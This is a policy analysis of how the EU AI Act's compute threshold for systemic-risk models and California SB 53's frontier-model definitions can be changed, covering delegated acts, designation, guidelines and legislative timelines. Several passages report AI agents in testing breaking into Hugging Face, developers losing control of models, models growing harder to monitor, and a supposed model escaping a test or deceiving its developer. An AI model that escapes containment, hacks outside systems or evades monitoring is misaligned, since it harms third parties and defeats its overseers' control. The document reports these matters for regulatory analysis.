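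As soon as the Commission adopts the act, it must notify the Parliament and the Council simultaneously. This starts a scrutiny period of three months, or six if either institution extends it. Either can object, but neither can amend the text. If the Commission proposed a threshold of 10^26 and the Parliament wanted 5 × 10^25, the Parliament could get its figure only by threatening to object. If neither institution objects within the scrutiny period, the act enters into force.

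The rules favour the Commission once it has decided to act, because an objection takes a large majority. Under Article 290, the Parliament needs a majority of all its members, including those absent, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. France and Germany could not block a lower threshold by themselves, nor could a minority in the Parliament block a higher one.

The Parliament and the Council can shorten the wait by both telling the Commission that they will not object, and the act can enter into force once the second has done so. Each has to organise its own decision, so early clearance tends to suit changes that nobody opposes. A change to this threshold will probably meet opposition.

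Article 97 lacks the urgency procedure found in many other EU laws, under which a delegated act applies immediately and the Commission must repeal it if Parliament or the Council objects. If a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP helped somebody carry out a serious cyberattack, the Commission could not lower the threshold immediately and answer objections later, so it would have to designate the model instead.

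Either institution can also revoke the power, with effect from the day after the decision is published in the Official Journal or from a later date set in the decision. Revocation is a poor way to oppose a particular act, because acts already in force remain valid. If Parliament revoked the power because it objected to a higher threshold, that threshold would stay in force and only new legislation could lower it.

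The power's first five-year term ends in the summer of 2029 and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months earlier. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the term ends, so by about the start of November 2028. This report is the closest the procedure comes to requiring the Commission to explain, by a set date, why it has or hasn't changed the threshold.

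### How long a delegated act takes

Only the scrutiny period has a fixed length. The table gives three timelines for changing the threshold, in months from the start of work. For comparison, it also gives the actual timing of a delegated act on how researchers can obtain data from the largest platforms, made under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

| Step | Fast | Typical | Slow | Researcher data access |
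|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence, drafting and expert consultation | 2 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Public feedback | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Revision, translation and adoption | 1 | 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Scrutiny by Parliament and Council | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Publication and entry into force | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5.5 | 15 | 33 | 30 |

In the fast calendar, the Commission changes only the number, relies on studies it already has, and meets the national experts during the month of public feedback. The Parliament and the Council then both clear the act within a month. In the typical calendar, the Commission gathers new evidence, receives enough criticism to need four months for revisions, and waits out the ordinary scrutiny period. The slow calendar uses the Commission's pace on the researcher-access act and adds a full extension of scrutiny. These are all estimates, and the typical one is the least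 certain because there is no earlier amendment of this threshold to compare it with.

The Commission asked for evidence on researcher access in April 2023 and published a draft delegated act in October 2024. It extended the feedback period into December and adopted the act in July 2025. The act entered into force on 29 October 2025. The Commission's own preparation took about 26 of the 30 months from the call for evidence to entry into force, and the Parliament and the Council could scrutinise the act only after that.

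That act had to create a system for vetting researchers and handling their requests, which is much more work than replacing one number. A better comparison for the fast calendar is the act on the supervision fees that large platforms pay, also under the Digital Services Act. The Commission published a draft in December 2022 and adopted it in March 2023, and the Official Journal published the act that June, less than six months after the draft. The Commission had a strong reason to hurry because it needed the rules in place to collect the first fees that year.

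If work on the threshold began on 1 December 2026, the fast calendar would end in the middle of May 2027, the typical one at the start of March 2028 and the slow one in September 2029. At the fivefold annual rate that Epoch AI reports, the largest training runs would grow about twofold over the fast calendar, 7.5-fold over the typical one and more than 80-fold over the slow one. A threshold that matched the largest runs when the Commission began work could be badly out of date when it took effect, so the draft would have to allow for growth during the procedure as well as after it.

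### The dispute over the threshold, 2025–2026

France raised the issue first, at least among documents that reached the press. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025), published by the regulatory news service MLex, covered a French government paper dated 20 January 2025. In that paper, France asked the Commission to update the threshold, the reference criteria and the indicators by 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models would begin to apply. It also asked for a "legislative pause". A delegated act suited both requests because it would change the rules without reopening the law. But France had left the Commission a little over six months, barely more than the fast calendar allows.

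In the Commission's first public response, spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law that large numbers of models had probably been trained with more compute than the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities were possible with less. He said the threshold should change over time and that benchmarks and indicators should supplement it, but he did not say whether it should rise or fall. Out-Law wrote that raising it would fit the Commission's promise to "cut red tape", and that lowering it would recognise what DeepSeek had achieved.

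*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission filed in the German parliament's lobbying register, urged the Commission to speed up a delegated act raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before 2 August 2025. It argued that a threshold of 10^25 would cover less capable models than the legislature had intended. The submission responded to a consultation that the Commission opened in late April. Because of the three-month scrutiny period, the Commission would have had to adopt the act by about 1 May to meet the August date. That was already impossible unless both the Parliament and the Council agreed to clear the act early.

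The submission argues that direct evaluation of capabilities would be the best replacement for compute, but recommends it only as an optional alternative for now because benchmarks are so unsettled. It also opposes adding the compute used to modify a model to the compute used to train the original, because a small company could then enter the upper tier by making a minor change to a model just below 10^25 FLOP. Companies might avoid small safety improvements to stay out of that tier. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would only move this problem to models just below the new threshold.

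By the summer the Commission seemed to be preparing to update the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that it planned to brief member states on 18 September at a meeting of the European AI Board, where their representatives coordinate on the Act. France and Germany had been pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, supported a revision together with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Act already lets a provider argue that its model is an exception, so they presumably wanted an easier or clearer route. The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider plans to simplify digital law.

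That separation became harder to maintain. *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Board's September meeting had slipped to 24 October because preparations for the Act as a whole were running late. In the same month Germany raised the issue in its requests for the Digital Omnibus, the simplification package. *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* (heise online) reported that Germany wanted criteria for the upper tier that went beyond computing power, but gave no new number. The Commission could have met much of this request without the Omnibus, using its existing powers over benchmarks and designation criteria.

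The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 left the compute threshold unchanged. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the proposal had missed a chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold" (Armangau, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, dated 8 July 2026, also left the threshold in Article 51 unchanged, but amended Article 97 to add new delegated powers over other parts of the Act.

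In the meantime the Commission had ranked its work for 2026 in an internal document. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported in February that the Commission had given lower priority to several measures, including the criteria for designating models with systemic risk (Article 52(4)) and the method for estimating energy consumption (Article 53(5)). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises the same reporting, but its headline lists a "compute-threshold review" among the priorities. Both accounts can be right if the Commission meant to study the compute threshold while postponing the criteria. LexisNexis also notes that "de-prioritised" did not necessarily rule out adoption that year.

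A review did not commit the Commission to changing the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The threshold was unchanged when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers that August. On 23 November 2026, the European Commission's online edition of the Act still gave it as 10^25.

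### Why the duty to update has not forced a decision

The words "shall adopt" in Article 51(3) only weakly bind the Commission, because it is the first to decide when a change is "necessary". LexisNexis points out that the Commission can also choose when to adopt its secondary measures if a law sets no date.

When the legislature wants a duty performed on time, it can set a deadline, as it did in the Omnibus. The text in *AI Act Documents* requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 under the new power in Article 2(13) to limit the Act's requirements for regulated products. Article 51(3) sets no such deadline.

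A deadline matters because a member state, the Parliament or the Council can sue the Commission for failing to act, under Article 265 of the treaty, if it misses the date. Sweden sued after the Commission missed a December 2013 deadline to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals in biocides. The EU's General Court ruled for Sweden in December 2015, finding that the Commission had a clear duty and had not performed it. Even so, the Commission did not adopt the criteria until September 2017.

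A government that sued over the AI threshold would have a much weaker case. It would first have to call on the Commission to act and give it two months to respond. The Commission could reply that it had reviewed the evidence and found no change necessary, and a court would hesitate to overrule it on a technical question where the evidence is mixed. The government would also have to specify which change was necessary. France would presumably want a higher threshold, while someone worried about DeepSeek's methods might want a lower one.

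The Commission has no duty to act by a deadline, but that does not make waiting a mistake. The best argument for waiting is that it is unclear whether the threshold should go up or down, and an error would be slow to correct. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, raising the threshold to 10^26 at the end of 2026 would remove 53 models from the upper tier. If some of them proved dangerous, the Commission would need another delegated act to lower the threshold again, which typically takes 15 months. It could designate individual models sooner, but only those it knew about.

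Keeping the threshold stable also has some value. Providers spent 2025 and 2026 preparing for duties at 10^25 FLOP, and a company halfway through a six-month training run has good reason to want the rule that applied when it started. Exceptions and designations also reduce the effect of a badly set threshold. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules only since August 2026, and it would learn far more from a year of notifications and model documentation than from outside estimates about which models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP deserve attention.

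However, leaving the threshold unchanged also alters the rule's effect. As training runs grow and training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold places a greater burden on ordinary developers and becomes less effective at covering small, powerful models. Exceptions and designations can correct this only one model at a time, which becomes less practical as the number of models grows.

On balance, the Commission had good reasons not to set a new threshold in 2025, when enforcement had not begun and the evidence was thin, but they do not justify delaying the preparation. Gathering evidence and drafting take six of the 15 months in the typical calendar, and the Commission could do both before choosing a direction. It could, for example, draft one version that raises the threshold and another that adds benchmarks for smaller models. With the drafts ready, an amendment could take effect about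 nine months after the Commission decided to act. The "compute-threshold review" on its list of priorities for 2026 may have been the start of that work, but the Commission has published no draft.

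## Widening EU coverage without amending the AI Act

The Commission can also extend the AI Act's duties, or ask more of companies already subject to them, without changing the Act's text. It can designate a single model, revise its published interpretation of the Act, or question one provider. Neither the Parliament nor the Council can block these steps, so they can take effect sooner than a delegated act, though most achieve less.

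| Measure | What the measure can tighten | Who must agree | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | One model below 10^25 FLOP enters the upper tier | The Commission | No known case |
| Guidelines | The Commission's reading of which models and companies the Act covers | The Commission | Three months from draft to final text (2025) |
| Code of practice | How signatories carry out duties they already have | The Commission and the AI Board, then each company that signs | Just over nine months (2024–2025) |
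| Template for training-data summaries | The detail that every provider must publish | The Commission | About six months (2025) |
| Request for information | What one provider must tell the AI Office | The Commission | Three weeks from the start of its enforcement powers (2026) |

### Designating a model below the threshold

Under Article 51, a model below 10^25 FLOP enters the upper tier if the European Commission decides that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of models with high-impact capabilities. The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which it can amend by delegated act. These cover the model's size and number of users, as well as its capabilities, including the kinds of input and output it handles, its autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can access. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for an overall assessment, so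 a model need not meet every criterion.

If the European model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP can run code and work for hours without supervision, the criteria on tools and autonomy support designating it. But a model that excels at breaking into computer systems and is mediocre at everything else doesn't obviously match the most advanced models, which is the Act's test for high-impact capabilities. The Commission could argue that the model's impact is equivalent even if its general capabilities are not. But Recital 111 connects impact with reach, so this argument would be harder to make for a model with few customers. The legal case for designation is stronger for a small model that nearly matches the most advanced models in general capabilities than for a narrow, dangerous one.

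According to Recital 111, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only after release, or once other companies start using it. The Commission can designate a model at any time, so it can act on such late discoveries. To learn of them, it relies partly on its scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under *Article 90* in the European Commission's edition, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the upper tier. The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and name a contact at the provider. Under the panel's working rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), any member can start preparing an alert without waiting for the Commission to ask, but sending it takes a majority of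 the members, or 31 of the 60.

An alert is useful mainly because it makes investigation easier; it doesn't oblige the Commission to designate anything. Normally the Commission can question the provider of such a model only about the provider's existing duties. After an alert, once it has informed the AI Board, the Commission may use its investigative powers to assess the matter raised. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the Commission can then request documents or test the model itself, and that the results may lead to a designation.

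The panel can also ask for information before it is ready to send an alert. A member whom the Commission has appointed to lead a task can propose requesting information from a provider, with the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office may refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, or foresees a risk to confidential data.

If the European Commission decides to test a model, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request the model's weights (its trained parameters) and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. Officials can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what they do. The Commission does not need a separate selection procedure to appoint members of the scientific panel to run the tests.

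The Commission took almost fifteen months to appoint the panel after adopting its rules in March 2025. It published a call for experts that June and appointed them on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The delay left a gap in supervision because there was no panel to send qualified alerts for ten months of the year before the Commission gained full investigative powers. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on those alerts during that year, which began in August 2025.

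The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of their models, how well people can still monitor advanced models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions no alert, and there is no public sign that the Commission has designated a model. The Commission could keep at least part of an alert confidential, but a designation should be easier to see because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of upper-tier models.

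### How a provider can contest a designation

A provider that notifies the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP can claim an exception, but the AI Act gives no equivalent to a provider whose model the Commission designates. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does give that provider a right to be heard before the Commission decides. The AI Act sets no period for this, but when the Commission plans to fine a provider, it must give the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing to its preliminary findings, and it would probably allow a similar period here.

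After a designation, the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. Under Article 52, as the European Commission publishes it, the request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must consider the request but doesn't have to reassess the model. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. Reassessment might loosen the rules for a model if its provider can show that newer models have far surpassed it.

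A provider that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start has no new reasons to offer, so it would have to sue in the EU's General Court within two months. The case can take years, and the duties normally apply in the meantime. The online retailer Zalando sued in June 2023 after the Commission designated it as a very large platform under the Digital Services Act, and the court dismissed the case in September 2025.

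The Digital Services Act also gives a rough idea of how fast the Commission can designate. Platforms had to publish their user numbers by 17 February 2023, and the Commission designated the first 19 services on 25 April, less than ten weeks later. It only had to compare those numbers with a threshold of 45 million users. To designate an AI model, it would have to gather evidence about capabilities, perhaps test the model, and give the provider a chance to respond. A reasonable guess is that this would take three to six months.

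Designation could also help in an emergency. The Commission could order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market, on preliminary evidence that a newly designated provider had breached its duties. The case has to be urgent, with a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

### Changing the guidelines

The European Commission can move some of the Act's practical boundaries by changing its guidelines. Its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are meant to help companies work out whether they have duties under the Act. Between the draft of 22 April 2025 and the final text of 18 July, the Commission raised the working threshold for general-purpose models tenfold, from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP.

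Meta trained its smallest Llama 2 model, which has seven billion parameters, on two trillion tokens. That comes to 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP by the approximation in the first section. The model would have counted as general-purpose under the draft, but it does not under the final text. The Commission made this change in less than three months and could reverse it just as quickly.

The guidelines also treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, that means more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model in the upper tier and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

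Few modifications are that large. Even DeepSeek's extensive work to turn its V3 model into R1 used only about a quarter as much compute as V3 itself, or about 20% of R1's total. Another company doing the same work on V3 would have stayed below the limit. Lowering the fraction from a third to a fifth would bring such companies in. The Commission says in the guidelines that it will review them in light of enforcement experience, court judgments and technical change, and that it may amend or withdraw them.

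The Commission can't use guidelines to replace the 10^25 FLOP figure, which is in the Act, but it can use them to change which computation counts towards it. Recital 111 includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment," and gives synthetic data generation as an example. When a provider distils a smaller model from a larger one, the current guidelines don't count the larger model's training. If the Commission started counting it, a 9 × 10^24 FLOP model distilled from a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model would enter the upper tier, as would every other distilled model in a similar position. This may be the broadest tightening open to the Commission without a delegated act, but it would invite a lawsuit because the larger model's compute did not directly train the smaller one.

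Because the guidelines don't bind providers, a provider generally can't sue until it faces a decision based on them, such as a fine. If the court agreed with the provider's reading, it would annul the decision, and the Commission would in practice have to rewrite that part of the guidelines.

Guidelines also limit the Commission. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, a 2005 case about competition fines, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can't depart from its own published rules in an individual case without reasons compatible with equal treatment. A company that trained a model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP can therefore rely on the current guidelines until the Commission changes them. Loosening through guidelines is more dependable than tightening, because providers can rely on a looser reading from the day it is published, while a stricter one can be challenged until a court accepts it.

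The Commission has also offered a broad interpretation without putting it in guidelines. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Some lawyers, including Huijts, argue that the Act doesn't cover models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This argument would extend the rules to models that a company has never offered for sale. A provider that disagreed would have good grounds to go to court, because an escape is different from a product launch and an official's remark carries less weight than published guidelines.

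### The code of practice and the training-data template

The code of practice details how a provider can meet its duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the upper tier. Independent experts began drafting it in autumn 2024, and the Commission published it in July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. The AI Board then endorsed it, as Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* recounts.

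A stricter code would not cover any new models, but it could require more of companies that sign. Under the transparency chapter, for example, signatories generally have 14 days to answer a request for documentation, and a revision could shorten that. Under the Act, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate revisions as appropriate, but it would still have to persuade companies to accept them, since a company can refuse to sign a new version. In July 2025 Meta declined to sign the original, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the Act, but they can show compliance another way.

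The Commission can also try to raise expectations without revising the code. Under Commitment 8, a company must decide who is responsible for overseeing systemic risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is done properly. In October 2026 the EU's Publications Office released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets the commitment and turns its central measure into a detailed checklist. A signatory that ignored the checklist would not automatically break the code, but it might have to explain how else it had divided up the work. Such reports are easier to produce than a new code, but also easier for companies to dispute.

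The template for training-data summaries is stronger in one respect, because every provider of a general-purpose model must follow it without having to sign it, even for an open-source model. The AI Office showed stakeholders a preliminary version in January 2025, and the Commission adopted the final template that July, shortly before the duty to publish a summary took effect. Providers must list their main data collections and explain their other sources, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). The Commission could use the template to ask for a finer breakdown, which would be public. It couldn't use it to ask about dangerous capabilities, because the legal duty covers only the content used for training.

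### Requests for information

A request for information changes what one provider has to disclose, and the Commission can tailor it to events. Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's edition, the Commission can demand the provider's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may choose to hold a structured dialogue with the provider first.

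Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That was three weeks after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that is less plausible because it was a Saturday. The Office called each letter a "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company can decline to answer a simple request about a product built on AI models. But Article 91 requires providers of the models themselves to "supply the information requested", and the Commission can fine them if they don't.

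The requests to more than 30 companies covered training data and copyright. A second set covered security, independent external evaluations, and how providers monitor their models after release. Mätzler reports that providers in the upper tier received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to *KI-Angriffe*, a German-language news agency report.

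These two companies' dealings with the Commission show how quickly its questions can change. On 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers began, officials said that both companies had told them about hacking incidents involving the companies' models before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, relayed by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

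Adding an item on monitoring to the documentation annexes by delegated act would typically take about 15 months. The Commission put its question to two leading developers within four months of gaining its powers. But other developers don't have to answer it, and it doesn't become a regular duty even for these two, so the Commission would have to ask again about the next models. A future Commission could also loosen this kind of disclosure simply by sending fewer requests.

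### Limits of capacity and coverage

All of these measures need staff, and designation needs the most per model. When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 employees, who would also handle research funding and innovation policy. Even if all 140 worked only on supervising the 77 models that Kumar and Manning expect above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, there would be fewer than two people per model and nobody left to search for dangerous models below the threshold. The Office also oversees certain products built on the models, including some on very large online platforms.

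Outside experts can provide only limited help. The Commission pays members of the scientific panel to lead or contribute to tasks that the AI Office requests. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are apparently unpaid, although this is when the panel might notice something that officials have missed. The Commission has also invited bids for technical assistance with AI safety, including a contract to evaluate AI agents.

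In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. Verification matters particularly just below the threshold, where a company that underestimates its compute notifies nobody. Designation could correct the mistake, but the AI Office would need independent evidence to detect it.

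The voluntary code has a related weakness, since the companies most willing to accept stricter commitments are likely to be those that already take more precautions. A tougher code may therefore add burdens where they are needed least. Designation doesn't require the company's consent, but it covers only one model. Under the guidelines, the provider's later versions count as the same model if they come from the same main training run. A new training run produces a new model, which would need its own designation if it also stayed below 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, another company could match the 9 × 10^24 FLOP model a year later with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the AI Office would have to find and assess that model separately.

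## Updating California's SB 53 definitions

The California Department of Technology can recommend new definitions for SB 53 in a yearly report under Business and Professions Code section 22757.14, but only the Legislature can adopt them. State officials have one rulemaking power that affects disclosure, but they can't use it to cover more models.

### What the Department reviews

| Term | Current definition | What an update should cover | Main duties that depend on it |
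|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Models at the frontier of AI development | None directly, but the other two definitions rest on it |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Developers who are themselves at the frontier | Basic transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates | Well-resourced frontier developers | A published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |

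A new compute threshold would change who falls under all three definitions, while a new revenue threshold would only move developers between the lighter and heavier duties. According to *SB 53*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, a developer with revenue below $500 million only has to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Lowering the revenue threshold to $100 million would make more developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk. It would not affect the company from the first section, which has revenue of $2 billion but trained its largest model with 9 × 10^25 operations.

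To cover that company, the Legislature would have to lower the compute threshold or use a different measure. According to the committee's analysis, the Department may recommend criteria based on what models can do. But the statute directs the Department to aim for models "at the frontier", and a model that is excellent at breaking into computers but ordinary at everything else may not qualify.

The review also leaves out most of what SB 53 requires, including the 15-day deadline for incident reports, the contents of transparency reports and the definition of a critical safety incident. Under that definition, losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. If a model escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it, unless the model had deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe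 materially more likely. The Department could mention this problem in its report, but section 22757.14 doesn't require it to.

### Five considerations that can conflict

The Department must take five things into account:

1. Similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, regulations or guidance.
2. Input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
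3. Whether a developer can tell, before it starts training or releases a model, that the law will apply.
4. How complicated it is to work out who is covered.
5. Whether outsiders can check the answer without relying on the developer.

The simplest way for the Department to cover the model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would be to recommend the EU's figure of 10^25. This would match an existing foreign threshold, and developers could apply it as early and as easily as the present one. But it would also cover many models that the definition is supposed to leave out, because dozens of models already exceed 10^25 and many of them are well behind the frontier.

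A capability test would identify the right models more accurately than a compute threshold, but it would be harder to apply in advance and harder for outsiders to check. The Department could combine the two by recommending that a model count as a frontier model only if it exceeds a lower compute threshold and also meets a capability test. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would then know in advance that the model might be covered, but not whether it would be. The statute doesn't rank the five considerations, so the Department could defend any of these recommendations.

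If a federal law or regulation defines one of these terms, however, the Department "shall align" its recommendation with that definition, to the extent that this is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress set a threshold of 10^27, the Department would probably have to recommend loosening California's law to match, unless it could explain why doing so would defeat the law's purposes. The Legislature could still reject the recommendation.

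For now there seems to be no federal compute threshold to follow. A recent order from President Trump sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but lets the director of the National Security Agency choose the threshold, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Even if the director picks one, it may not bind the Department, which must consider federal guidance but has to align only with a law or regulation. A threshold chosen for a voluntary scheme looks more like guidance.

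### How the Attorney General lost the power to change the definition

California legislators had twice tried to let officials update the definition themselves. SB 1047, the broader safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. In his veto message, Newsom wrote that any effective framework had to keep pace with the technology. He then appointed a group of experts, who advised policymakers to keep the ability to change both a threshold's numbers and what it measures.

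An earlier version of Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer", the term that then decided who was covered. Under the text reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, the Attorney General "may adopt regulations" to do this by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. If the Attorney General did nothing, the old definition would stay in force.

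The Attorney General could use this power to cover only "well-resourced large developers at the frontier". If smaller or less advanced developers became dangerous, the Attorney General could only propose a law to the Legislature. The company with $2 billion in revenue is plainly well-resourced, so the Attorney General could have covered it by arguing that a model a tenth below the threshold was close enough to the frontier. The Attorney General could not have covered a start-up with the same model and almost no revenue.

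The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the power by arguing that the governor's experts had asked for adaptable thresholds. It added that the Attorney General would have to apply criteria from the experts' report and could never extend the rules beyond the largest developers.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce agreed that the definition had to adapt, and warned that a compute threshold could soon be obsolete. But it argued that the Attorney General lacked expertise in AI and shouldn't have "unfettered or unchecked authority" to decide who was subject to the law. The coalition also wrote that the word "may" made updates optional, so the Attorney General could just as easily wait five years, and a yearly review by a legislative committee might do more to keep the definition current.

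One opponent, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, gave priority to other issues. Its letter of 21 August, *Senate Bill 53* (2025), described the Attorney General's power in one sentence and spent far more space on audits, incident reports and the definition of catastrophic risk. The power had been removed by 5 September. The committee's September analysis lists its removal among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The other changes included dropping the mandatory audits due to start in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

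The coalition overstated how free the Attorney General would have been. A California agency issuing a regulation normally has to publish the text, accept comments for at least 45 days and get approval from the Office of Administrative Law, and anyone affected can challenge the result in court. The objection about expertise is stronger, especially since the Attorney General also enforces SB 53 and would have decided both whom to cover and whom to sue. But the Department of Technology isn't an obvious expert either, since the committee describes its existing job as approving and overseeing the state's own information technology projects.

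Rulemaking might not have been quick. The California Privacy Protection Agency proposed rules on automated decision-making in November 2024 and narrowed them the following spring after objections from industry and the governor. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, just over 13 months after the proposal. A change to one number should take less time, perhaps six to nine months. The bigger advantage would have been that the Attorney General could start at any time of year, without a majority in either house.

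Not every change helped developers. Under the July amendments, a company with revenue below $100 million would have had no duties at all, however large its models. The final law gives light duties to every developer above the compute threshold. It also replaces an official's optional power to update the definitions, which might never have been used, with a review that the Department must carry out every year. The review is a weaker power, but making it compulsory partly answers the coalition's complaint about the word "may".

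### The first review

The California Department of Technology collected public input through an online form with a field for each of the three definitions, and planned information sessions on how to use the form. It said it would review only input received before 1 June 2026. The Department may publish the responses with their authors' names, but none appear to be public, so it isn't clear whether companies asked for higher thresholds or safety groups for lower ones.

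People were also told not to submit confidential information on the form, so a developer couldn't use it to share unpublished test results showing that its smaller models were catching up with its largest ones. The Department could get some evidence from the Office of Emergency Services, which may share incident reports with other state bodies. But the Office's first yearly summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, the same day as the Department's report. Public submissions also closed more than a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they could not have discussed that attack. The Department can still consider it, since the statute requires the Department to assess recent developments.

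California's register of agency reports (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*) showed no filing on 7 August 2026. The Department still had almost five months to submit the report.

Lawyers disagree about how the definitions will change. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats the yearly review as a guard against "scope creep", in which growing training runs bring in developers that the law wasn't meant to cover. Preventing this would mean raising the threshold. A July 2026 article in the National Law Review predicts that the definitions "will likely expand over time". The statute's wording favours Orrick's view, since it repeatedly refers to developers at the frontier. But the committee's September analysis cites more efficient training, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

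### From the report to a binding change

The report will be too late for the 2026 session. The Legislature passed its last bills of the year on 31 August, and the governor's deadline to sign them was 30 September, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The earliest realistic chance is therefore a bill in the 2027 session. An ordinary bill signed that autumn would take effect on 1 January 2028.

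The Legislature can move faster with an urgency statute, which takes effect as soon as the governor signs it. The bill needs a two-thirds vote in each house and must explain why public peace, health or safety requires immediate action. The 2027 dates in the table are estimates, except the report's deadline and the ordinary effective date.

| Step | Ordinary statute | Urgency statute |
|---|---|---|
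| Public input closes | 1 June 2026 | 1 June 2026 |
| Department's report due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Votes needed in the 80-member Assembly | 41 | 54 |
| Votes needed in the 40-member Senate | 21 | 27 |
| Legislature passes the bill | September 2027 | April 2027 |
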